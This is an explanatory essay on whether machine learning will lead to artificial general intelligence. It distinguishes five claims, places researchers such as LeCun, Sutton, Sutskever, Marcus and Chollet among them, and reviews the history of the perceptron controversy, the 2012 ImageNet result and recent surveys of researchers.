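# Will machine learning lead to artificial general intelligence? Believers, disbelievers and the view between them

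## What do believers and disbelievers disagree about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Most recent progress in AI has come from machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data or experience instead of following rules that people write by hand. Some researchers believe machine learning will produce AGI given enough computing power and data. Others think it can't, or that the kind now in use can't. A third group expects AGI to contain machine-learned components inside a larger system that people design.

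The camps are harder to tell apart than they sound. "Machine learning" covers anything from a formula with two learned numbers to the largest chatbot, and "AGI" has several competing definitions. A researcher who dismisses chatbots may also be investing a billion dollars in another kind of neural network.

### Written rules and learned rules

In the 1970s, AI researchers asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and coded the answers as hundreds of if-then rules, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. In this approach, called symbolic AI, a program manipulates explicit symbols, such as "fever" and "infection", using rules that people have stated. The program therefore lacked any expertise that the doctors couldn't put into words.

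A toy rule of this sort might read: if the patient has a fever and a high white-cell count, suspect an infection. For a learned version, the programmer leaves open how much each sign matters. The program computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁ × fever + w₂ × count))

where p is the estimated chance of infection, "fever" and "count" are 1 if the patient has the sign and 0 if not, and w₁ and w₂ are adjustable numbers, the weights. Both weights start at 0, which gives every patient p = 0.5. Now the program reads the record of a patient who had both signs and did have an infection. The right answer was 1 and the estimate was 0.5, so the program raises each weight by a tenth of the error, to 0.05, and the next patient with both signs gets 0.525. A feverish patient without an infection would pull the fever weight back down. After thousands of records the weights settle at values that no doctor stated and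 no programmer chose. Researchers call this procedure, many small corrections in whichever direction reduces the error, gradient descent.

Deep learning applies the same procedure to neural networks with many layers, in which later layers work on what earlier ones computed. A large language model (LLM) is a deep network that learns to predict text and is then usually trained further on feedback and rewards. The largest have hundreds of billions of weights. Scaling means using a larger model, more training data or more computing power while keeping the method broadly the same.

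Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, described a simple form of it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*. The model gets a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training uses that score as the signal for every step. In this form, the model learns nothing until it has proposed a solution.

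### Which AGI?

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, test whether a system matches a well-educated adult across the full range of mental abilities. They score ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. These models are now old, but under the same scoring rule, any model that gets zero for memory storage can't score above 90% overall.

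OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, lasting memory matters only as far as such work requires it.

Other definitions are based on learning instead of performance. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) separate AI that can do tasks out of the box from AI that can learn to do them. They put François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, on the learning side. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Sutskever also leans toward the learning side. He told Patel that by the usual understanding "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and makes up for it by learning on the job.

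A model could write excellent code and legal briefs but never change after training, and forget each client when the session closes. It might pass OpenAI's test, if most paid work can be done despite the forgetting or if outside software keeps notes for it. It would fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues by at least ten points. Under a definition based on learning, the result would depend on how quickly it picks up a job it has never seen. A believer and a disbeliever could agree on every fact about this model and still disagree about whether machine learning had produced AGI.

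Some definitions of AGI are much less demanding. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists. According to R&D World, he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, meant something close to human-level performance on any intellectual task at a computer, and said he was "70 to 80%" of the way there. Because the two men were using different definitions, their statements don't show that they disagree about the technology.

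Surveys have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and its authors checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that outperforms humans at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the wording.

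Definitions of AGI also differ on whether physical skills count. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, often uses driving as an example. He noted in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that nobody has built a car that drives itself under all conditions, while a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026, citing the Korea Herald). Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave motor skills out of their definition, so a system could score 100% under it and be unable to drive. LeCun would answer that the gap in driving shows that machines lack an understanding of the world, which would matter on any definition, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

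### Five claims that often pass for one

With a definition fixed, "machine learning will lead to AGI" can still mean several things:

1. Today's LLMs, made larger, will suffice.
2. Deep learning will suffice, perhaps with new architectures or training methods.
3. Some form of machine learning will suffice, whether or not it uses deep networks.
4. Machine learning is necessary, but AGI will also need parts that people design.
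5. Machine learning is not on the path, or AGI is impossible.

Claim 1 implies claim 2, and claim 2 implies claim 3, because an LLM is a deep network and deep learning is a form of machine learning. The reverse doesn't hold, so proof that LLMs will stall would refute claim 1 but not claims 2 or 3. Claim 4, that no amount of learning is enough without the designed parts, contradicts claim 3.

The border between claims 1 and 2 is blurry because the recipe for an LLM keeps changing. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that the companies have already moved from scaling pre-training, the initial stage of text prediction, to scaling reinforcement learning. Somebody who said "just make it bigger" in 2020 was endorsing a different method from somebody who says it now. It seems fair to count reinforcement learning under claim 1, since today's LLMs already use it, and to keep claim 2 for larger departures,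 such as a network whose weights keep changing while people use it. A helpful measure of the departure, from Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* in Astral Codex Ten, is how recent an ancestor AGI would share with present LLMs. That ancestor could be the transformer (the 2017 network design behind current chatbots), modern deep learning (which he dates to 2010), or only the neural networks of the 1950s.

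Claim 4 is trivial unless it means that a part people designed does some of the thinking in the finished system, as a logic engine would if it checked the inferences of a learned model. People choose the layers and training goal of every neural network, so if that counted as design, everyone would hold claim 4.

### Who holds which claim

The label "sceptic" is most misleading for LeCun. In May 2025 he said of reaching human-level AI by scaling up LLMs, "This is just not going to happen" (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*). At Brown University on 1 April 2026 he called the industry's bet on it "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He proposes instead a learned world model, a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, predicts the state that follows, and uses such predictions to plan. His preferred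 design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses images or sound into an abstract summary and makes predictions in that form, whereas an LLM predicts the next word. It learns through self-supervised learning, in which the data supply their own answers, such as the next moments of a video. All of this is deep learning, so LeCun rejects claim 1 but accepts claim 2, on the basis of which his company AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion.

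LeCun's tone varies. In June 2026, Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reported that he accepted better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". Only the quoted phrase is in his own words, and the concession is Observer's paraphrase. Four months later in Seoul, he again said that the next breakthrough would not come from LLMs, so the article is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

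LeCun belongs under claim 2, although a paper he wrote with Goldfeder and colleagues could be read as placing him under claim 5. The paper argues that human intelligence is not general at all and that no system with finite resources could be good at every computable task. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has objected that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these. Their objection is to the word "general", however, and they recommend self-supervised learning and world models as a way to build systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which fits claim 2.

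Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects LLMs for a different reason. In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he told Patel that they imitate what people say and have no goal of their own. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. Sutton also wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that methods able to exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Believers in scaling constantly quote the essay, so R&D World describes his criticism of LLMs as a public reversal, which seems overstated. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he traces the essay largely to his years of watching symbolic AI. He considers LLMs a positive example of its argument because they absorbed enormous computing power, and a negative one because they depend on a finite stock of human text. He holds claim 3 in principle,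 but in practice he is also close to claim 2, because the methods of his new company, Oak Lab, include a variant of the standard training algorithm for neural networks.

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist while the company scaled up its GPT models, and his is the clearest change of emphasis. He told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling, that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and that the field is back in an age of research. His confidence in learning seems intact. People learn mathematics and coding well, he argued, although evolution can't have prepared them for either, and from this he infers a machine learning principle that current models lack. (He also said there is "nothing deep learning can't do", but he was talking about one technical problem and it would be unfair to hang a creed on it.)

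The essayist Gwern Branwen comes closest to claim 1. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he argued that once researchers have a network design that scales, training larger versions of it will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. He was writing about neural networks in general, so his argument would still apply if the architecture changed.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds claim 4. In a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, reported by R&D World, he said that the mind has parts that work in different ways, and he argued for modular, hybrid systems. Since at least 2022, he has denied that scaling is a law of nature. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, argued similarly in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that improving LLMs step by step won't produce AGI in practice, though LLMs could be significant parts of a larger architecture.

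Chollet is a borderline case. In 2025 he co-founded the laboratory Ndea to combine deep learning with program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits a few examples. The search procedure is a designed part, which suggests that Chollet accepts claim 4. But Sutton's essay names both search and learning as methods that scale with computing power, so someone who agrees with Sutton might have few objections to Chollet's plan.

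Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no method, including machine learning, will produce artificial general intelligence. They say human intelligence arises from a complex system that no mathematical model can capture well enough to run on a computer.

| Person | Nearest claim | Statement behind the placement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gwern Branwen | 1, larger LLMs | *The Scaling Hypothesis*, 2020 |
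| Ilya Sutskever | 2, deep learning | Interview with Patel, November 2025 |
| Yann LeCun | 2, deep learning | Lecture at Brown University, April 2026 |
| Richard Sutton | 3, some machine learning (close to 2) | Interview with Patel, September 2025 |
| François Chollet | 4, learning plus designed parts (borderline) | Founding of Ndea, 2025 |
| Gary Marcus | 4, learning plus designed parts | Keynote in R&D World, October 2025 |
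| Ben Goertzel | 4, learning plus designed parts | *Generative AI vs. AGI*, 2023 |
| Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith | 5, impossible | *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, 2022 |

### Being unsure is not the middle view

Suppose one researcher gives a 50% chance that deep learning will suffice for AGI and a 50% chance that AGI is impossible. Another is 80% sure that AGI will need a learned model and a designed reasoning engine working together. Asked whether machine learning leads to AGI, both might say "partly" or "maybe", and their survey answers would look the same, even though the first gives no chance to the hybrid that the second expects. If somebody did build AGI, one could in principle test these views by removing any designed parts and checking whether the rest still worked. The second researcher predicts that it would fail, while the first predicts that no designed part would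 be essential.

Sutskever's interview gives an example of this difference. He was unsure whether ordinary training would supply a missing piece, but he did not claim that people must build it in by hand. He described a patient who lost his emotions through brain damage and stayed articulate, but became terrible at decisions and took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever suggested that evolution may have hard-coded something into people that tells them how well they are doing, and that they can't function without it. This could support the case for a designed part, but when Patel asked whether a model might pick up the same thing from pre-training, Sutskever said that it could, and that this was just "not 100% obvious".

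## How did the two camps form, and who is in them now?

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a small neural network that learned from its mistakes. The US Office of Naval Research helped pay for it. Transformer quotes a New York Times report that called the perceptron the "embryo" of a computer that would eventually walk, talk and know it existed. By 1971, when Rosenblatt died, most AI researchers had switched to writing rules by hand and considered neural networks a dead end.

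Today's argument about scaling is roughly the fourth round of that dispute. Each round raised a real technical question, and people's grants, students and reputations also depended on the answer.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. After each wrong output, it adjusts the weights slightly to bring the total closer to the correct side of the threshold. Rosenblatt and others proved that this procedure always finds weights that classify every training example correctly, if such weights exist.

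Sometimes no choice of weights and threshold works. One example is a hall lamp controlled by a switch at each end of the hall. The lamp should light when exactly one switch is up. The switches have weights w₁ and w₂, and the threshold is t. With both switches down, the total is 0 and the lamp must stay dark, so t ≥ 0. Either switch alone must light it, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. Both together must not, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. But if each weight exceeds t, their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t because t ≥ 0. The conditions contradict each other, so no amount of training will produce weights that work.

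Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved much more general results in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The lamp is the smallest case of parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd. Minsky and Papert showed that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its detectors covers every point in the picture, which defeats the purpose of a machine meant to combine many small, local observations.

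An extra layer easily solves the lamp problem. One middle unit responds if at least one switch is up, another responds if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Researchers in the 1960s knew this, but they lacked a good method for learning the weights of the middle units. Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgment" was that the extension to more layers was "sterile", but they had not proved that such a method was impossible, and they said that somebody should check their judgment.

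### How the first round ended

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, disagrees with the popular story that the book ended neural network research. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own funding and authorities, led people to read the proofs as showing that further progress was impossible. The meaning of the proofs remained open to dispute among researchers who worked on networks.

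The groups also left the field separately, as Olazaran (1993) describes in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford moved into adaptive filters for signal processing. The group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic AI and built Shakey, a robot that planned its actions with logic. Both groups had begun to move before the book came out. Rosenblatt never accepted the verdict against neural networks.

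Money played a part in how the camps formed. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a chapter of an online history of AI, cites testimony from Marvin Denicoff, who ran information sciences at the Office of Naval Research. He described a large gap between his office's support for Rosenblatt and what the defence research agency ARPA spent on symbolic AI. Minsky, who had worked on neural networks early in his career, led one of the laboratories ARPA funded.

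In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert mocked the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. But he also admitted that there had been some hostility behind the research, and that he and Minsky had disliked seeing money and effort go to network projects they considered misguided.

Olazaran's general theory makes a stronger claim than his history of the perceptron. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) holds that scientific evidence can always be read in more than one way, and that a dispute closes when one side has gathered too many allies and resources for the other to contest. On this account, the winner's technical superiority results from the dispute closing, so it can't also be the cause.

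That seems to go too far. A single-layer perceptron cannot solve the lamp problem, regardless of who receives funding. Training the middle layer was also an obstacle, and Olazaran himself calls it a "reverse salient", a military term for the part of a front line that lags behind the rest. His account is convincing, however, on the step from "nobody can train these yet" to "nobody should try". No theorem supported that step, and the later return of neural networks is good evidence that it was a mistake.

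AI research continued in the decade and a half after the book, when symbolic AI researchers built programs like the one that diagnosed infections. But the official version persists. Triple Ampersand (2020), an essay that follows Olazaran's distinction between official history and what researchers said among themselves, still mentions the common belief that the book stopped AI research for that period.

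### The revival, and Minsky's proposal

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method for training the middle layers, called backpropagation. It replaces the perceptron's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight causes a small change in the output. The program can then work out how much each middle unit contributed to a mistake:

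blame for a middle unit = error at the output × weight from that unit to the output × slope of the unit's curve

The program uses this figure to correct the weights leading into the unit. With more layers, it repeats the calculation backwards, one layer at a time. In the hall lamp example, the procedure can find useful middle units that nobody has specified, but it isn't guaranteed to succeed, as the single-layer procedure is.

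Paul Werbos had worked out the core of the method in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but few people in AI noticed. This supports Olazaran's case, because a solution to the main technical obstacle existed for a decade while the field regarded the matter as closed. When opinion in the field changed, funders changed their minds too, and DARPA (formerly ARPA) commissioned a study of neural networks in 1987.

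Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a new commentary arguing that little of significance had changed. That year, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked networks as a theory of thought, and the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince attacked a network that had supposedly learned the English past tense. Gary Marcus, now the best-known critic of scaling, did his doctorate under Pinker at MIT and inherited a position that was well developed before anyone had trained an LLM.

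Minsky then took a position that fits neither side. In a 1991 article in AI Magazine, he argued that purely numerical networks are bad at reasoning, that purely logical systems are bad at representing the loose associations on which judgement depends, and that it was time to build systems that combined both. This is an early statement of claim 4, that AGI needs learning together with parts that people design. In the official history, Minsky is the man who killed neural networks, but by 1991 he was asking for systems that contained them. He objected to anyone who wanted one kind of mechanism to do everything, including the logicians.

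### The image contest of 2012

Neural networks fell out of favor again in the 1990s, when other statistical methods did as well or better on the small datasets of the time. As late as 2008, the field's main demonstrations were still programs that read handwritten digits. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks, with modest support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research.

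The turning point was a contest called ImageNet, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep network, later known as AlexNet, which they had trained on two gaming graphics cards. The right label was missing from AlexNet's top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on visual features that people had designed.

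Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières told the story of this return in *Neurons Spike Back* (2018). In their account, the builders of a symbolic machine put their knowledge into the part that calculates, as rules, while the builders of a learning machine leave that part as empty as they can and let the data fill it. Seen this way, the 2012 result needed an enormous labelled dataset, cheap graphics chips and a public contest with a score nobody could dispute, as well as a better algorithm.

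Olazaran would count all of these as allies, which is partly right. But a contest with a hidden test set differs from a funding committee because a team with few friends can win it. The AlexNet team had much less institutional influence in computer vision than the people they beat. Within a few years nearly everybody in the field had switched to their method, including many who had spent their careers designing features by hand.

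The contest settled less than the ensuing excitement suggested. It showed that learned features beat designed ones at recognising images, but left open whether the same would hold for reasoning. Marcus wrote in The New Yorker that November that Hinton had built a better ladder, but "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon".

### Marcus against Bengio

On 23 December 2019, Marcus and Bengio debated the best way forward for AI before an audience in Montreal. The debate was about as close as the two traditions had come to a formal confrontation, since Bengio had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on deep learning.

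Despite the billing, Marcus and Bengio agreed that the networks of the time coped badly with situations unlike their training data, and that AI needed something like slow, deliberate reasoning. Marcus wanted to get this from a hybrid that combines a network with explicit operations on symbols. Bengio wanted to extend deep learning until it could reason, without adding parts of classical AI. He wanted to use mechanisms such as attention, which lets a network select the parts of its input that matter at each step.

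Of the five claims, Marcus was defending claim 4 and Bengio claim 2, that deep learning will suffice with new architectures or training methods. Neither defended claim 1, that larger versions of the existing models would be enough. Their remaining disagreement was partly about terminology. Bengio treated deep learning as a general approach that would keep changing, so if a future network learned to manipulate symbols, he could call it deep learning while Marcus could call it a hybrid. Their substantive disagreement was over whether people would have to build the symbolic operations into the system.

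### Changes of mind after GPT-3

Five months later OpenAI released GPT-3, an LLM with 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. It could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and most of the improvement came from its size. Gwern Branwen and others were soon seriously defending a claim that both debaters had passed over, that making models larger could lead to AGI.

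Some people then changed their minds, though about different questions. The clearest case is Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and was a sceptic for decades before he changed his mind about what networks can do. In The Economist in June 2022, he reported asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. It gave a date, and he took such answers as proof that there was nothing behind the fluency. A year later he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs about the world were collapsing, and that it was traumatic.

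Hinton's 2023 change of mind often appears in the same list, but it doesn't quite belong there. When he left Google, he said he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. But he had believed in neural networks since the 1970s, so only his estimate of the timing changed.

Sutskever has gone the other way and cooled on scaling, and LeCun has hardly moved at all. Most of these people, then, have stayed within deep learning even when the headlines said they had switched sides, and Hofstadter is unusual in having crossed a real boundary. (Famous converts are also a poor sample. Newspapers don't report that a professor still thinks what she thought in 2015.)

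### What researchers say when someone asks them

Surveys should be better evidence than anecdotes of who is in each camp, but only a few have asked about the route to AGI. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked for dates, and people who believe in scaling could give the same date as people who believe in hybrids.

An early exception is a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues of 480 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked whether scaling up existing techniques, with the resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% agreed, though respondents guessed on average that about 47% would. Researchers seem to have greatly overestimated their colleagues' support for this view. However, the survey was done before ChatGPT, and the question was about language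 applications, which are much narrower than AGI.

The figure that sceptics now quote most often comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. For AAAI (2025), a panel of 24 researchers surveyed the society's community on the future of the field and received 475 responses. Of these, 67% came from people based mainly in academia, 19% from people in corporate research, and about a fifth from students. North America accounted for 53% of the responses.

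The 76% is probably a share of only some of the 475 respondents, because they chose which themes to answer and many skipped most of them. In AAAI's study, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. If the AGI theme drew a share in this range, the 76% represents between about 110 and 200 people. The chapter on embodied AI warns about this self-selection, and the warning applies equally to AGI.

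The wording matters even more, because "scaling up current AI approaches" is close to claim 1, and people who disagree about almost everything else can doubt that claim. LeCun, Marcus and someone who thinks AGI is impossible could all tick "very unlikely". The 76% is therefore decent evidence that most of these researchers rejected claim 1 in early 2025, but it doesn't show how many of them rejected deep learning. It may also include researchers who thought scaling had a real chance of producing AGI. The UN's climate panel uses "unlikely" for probabilities of up to 33%, so a researcher who put the chance at 25% could reasonably have chosen that word.

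AAAI came closer to claim 4 with a question about reasoning. It asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% said at least half. This majority appears to support the middle view, but it represents only about 160 people, a large share of whom work on reasoning. It also isn't clear what the percentage measures. For example, a system that spends 1% of its computing time in a logic engine, but fails without it, could be counted as 1% symbolic or as 50%.

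The same respondents gave another answer that is hard to reconcile with this one. When AAAI asked which properties a process must have to count as reasoning, only 23.7% chose the use of a formal system and solver, and 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness. Many respondents probably understood "symbolic" loosely, though someone could also hold that ordinary reasoning needs no solver while human-level reasoning is half symbolic.

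| What the researchers asked | Who answered | Result | Claim it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will scaled-up existing techniques solve practically any important language problem? (2022) | 480 language researchers | 17% agreed | 1, but only for language |
| Will scaling up current approaches yield AGI? (AAAI) | An unstated part of 475 | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" | 1 |
| What minimum share of symbolic techniques does human-level reasoning need? (AAAI) | About 55% of 475 | 61.8% said at least half | 4, loosely |
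| How important is it to integrate learning and reasoning approaches? (AAAI) | Those who answered on reasoning | 76.9% gave 6 or 7 out of 7 | None; it concerns research priorities |

Press reports have blurred these distinctions. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that AAAI asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, and that the vast majority of respondents said no. That would mean they rejected claim 2, which would be a much bigger result. The article seems to have merged the question about scaling with the one about symbolic techniques.

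All of these answers are also more than a year and a half old, a long time in this field. More recent impressions conflict. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) called LeCun's doubts about scaling LLMs "more or less consensus" and said it was rare to find anybody who disagreed. American Affairs' *Between Hype and History*, a review of a book of interviews by Dwarkesh Patel, describes a San Francisco community where many leading researchers expect superintelligence within a decade.

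Both could be accurate. A researcher may expect AGI soon and still think it will take more than scale, because the laboratories keep changing their methods. The two writers may also know different people. The review describes a small world whose members share employers and house parties (all seven founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI), and notes that Patel's book leaves out LeCun and Marcus. Chollet is the book's main dissenter. When Patel asked his interviewees for a date, those who gave one named years between 2025 and 2040. The reviewer takes the disagreements in the book as a sign that this is more than hype, which would sound more uniform. But if an editor picks mostly people who think very powerful AI may be near, they can agree on that while disagreeing about everything else.

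### Who gains from which answer

The big laboratories have a financial interest in the claim that more computing power leads to AGI, because it helps them justify their enormous spending on data centres to investors. The definition of AGI has also had financial consequences. Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, some terms depended on whether an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

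The spending does not prove that the laboratories believe claim 1, though. Semafor points out that LLMs are useful products and that every large technology company now has to be good at scaling them, whether or not they lead to AGI. It also dismisses the word "superintelligence" in the name of Meta's AI team as marketing.

Critics have money at stake too. LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His new company, AMI Labs, has since raised a billion dollars, an investment that makes most sense if LLMs are a dead end. Sutskever told Patel that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion. That is much less than OpenAI has, so the company would benefit if ideas mattered more than computing power. Marcus has founded AI companies, and his reputation rests largely on his case against scaling.

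Discussions of interests rarely mention academics, who dominate the AAAI sample, but they should. In the introduction to its report, AAAI notes that corporate researchers have much easier access to the necessary hardware, and that this calls the role of academic research into question. Most university laboratories have little to contribute if scale is all that matters, but more if AGI needs new ideas. The report's chapter on reasoning shows a milder form of the same interest. Its three chairs have all worked on formal methods such as constraint solving and automated planning. When few respondents said that reasoning requires a formal solver, the chapter suggested communicating the success of formal techniques better.

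One way to judge whether an interest shaped someone's opinion is to check which came first. LeCun argued against scaling LLMs while he worked for Meta, which was scaling them, so AMI Labs can't be the source of his view. Hinton stuck with neural networks through years when it harmed his career. Sutskever's case is less clear, because he founded his company in June 2024 and announced that December that pre-training as the field knew it would end. He may have founded the company because he had already changed his mind, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

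Sincere opinions can still reflect where the money goes, because investors choose whom to fund. Companies with the computers can hire people who believe in scaling, and investors can give a billion dollars to the sceptics with the boldest alternatives, without bribing anyone. The result is two groups of honest people who are each more certain than the evidence warrants. The number of famous names on either side is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

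None of this shows who is right. Papert admitted that *Perceptrons* came partly from hostility and rivalry over funds, but its theorems are still correct. Minsky and Papert's hunch that adding layers would be fruitless was wrong, and the theorems did not support it. Someone's interest in the outcome is a reason to give less weight to their hunches, but not to a proof or to a benchmark result that other people can reproduce.

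### Why people talk about "belief"

Much of the present dispute consists of hunches, which is one reason for its religious vocabulary. People in the industry use "AGI-pilled" to describe someone who, by *American Affairs*' definition, has concluded that AI will be a very big deal, without committing to a date or architecture. Sutskever reportedly led OpenAI staff in a chant of "Feel the AGI". *Transformer* says the other camp has little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, "just a hunch" that such a crude strategy couldn't create superintelligence.

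Will Douglas Heaven made the harshest version of this point in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review, October 2025). He argued that the idea of AGI resembles a conspiracy theory because it is vague enough to survive any missed deadline, and because its believers expect salvation or doom and feel they can see what others can't. He also thinks the idea has taken over an industry and distorted its priorities.

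The comparison is partly unfair. A conspiracy theory normally claims that a hidden group is secretly causing events, whereas the AI companies announce their plans in press releases. A belief can also be true even if it attracts zealots. Rosenblatt's admirers in the 1950s were far too excited about a machine that couldn't control a hall lamp, but the research programme behind it led to today's LLMs.

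Heaven's argument about vagueness is stronger. No setback can disprove "Machine learning will lead to AGI eventually", since the believer can always ask for another decade or another architecture. "Something essential is missing" has the same problem, because the sceptic can name a new missing thing whenever a model acquires the old one. Claim 1 is easier to test than either, because it ties AGI to a particular kind of model and a particular way of improving it. A long run of larger LLMs that stopped getting better would count heavily against it.

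## Why do believers expect machine learning to be enough?

Believers argue that the brain is a learning network, that general methods have repeatedly outperformed hand-built knowledge, that predicting varied data well requires a model of whatever produced the data, and that performance improves predictably with scale. Only the last argument is specifically about making today's models larger, so the other three could hold even if LLMs stopped improving.

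### The brain

1. People have general intelligence, and it comes from their brains.
2. A brain is a network of fairly simple units that acquires many of its abilities by changing its connections in response to experience.
3. Such a network doesn't need living cells in order to work.
4. So an artificial learning network could have general intelligence.

Gwern Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that intelligence is simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience on an enormous scale, and that human brains look much like enlarged primate brains. Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) is a dialogue between an invented Believer and an invented Skeptic. The Believer cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who showed that a human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. Rodents with relatively big brains have far fewer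 neurons than their brain mass would suggest. The Believer infers that primates happened to evolve a brain layout that scales well, much as the transformer scales better than earlier networks.

Landgrebe and Smith would reject step 3, since they think no computer can capture what a brain does. Most of the other disbelievers could accept the whole argument, because it shows only that some learning network could be generally intelligent, not that gradient descent on text will find it. The rodent example suggests that this gap matters, since enlarging the wrong layout brings much less benefit.

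Infants also don't start from nothing. According to Transformer, sceptics of scaling are convinced that evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient that training on text can't recreate. A believer can reply that evolution had no designer, so inborn structure doesn't prove that people must design it. That seems right in principle, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years. If repeating that search is impractical, engineers may have to build what it found by hand. In that case the brain would be an example of claim 4, that AGI needs designed parts as well as learning.

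In 2020, Gwern interpreted DeepMind as holding a similar view, which he called the "weak scaling hypothesis". On this view, researchers have to invent the brain's modules one at a time but can then scale up each one. Richard Sutton also reasons from biology but concludes that LLMs are the wrong place to start. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, because language is a thin layer on top.

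### The Bitter Lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton's own case for general methods is historical:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. In 70 years of AI research, building in human knowledge has helped at first and then stopped helping, and general methods that could use more computation have overtaken it.
3. The same will happen with the abilities that AI still lacks.
4. So AGI will come from general methods and not from hand-built knowledge.

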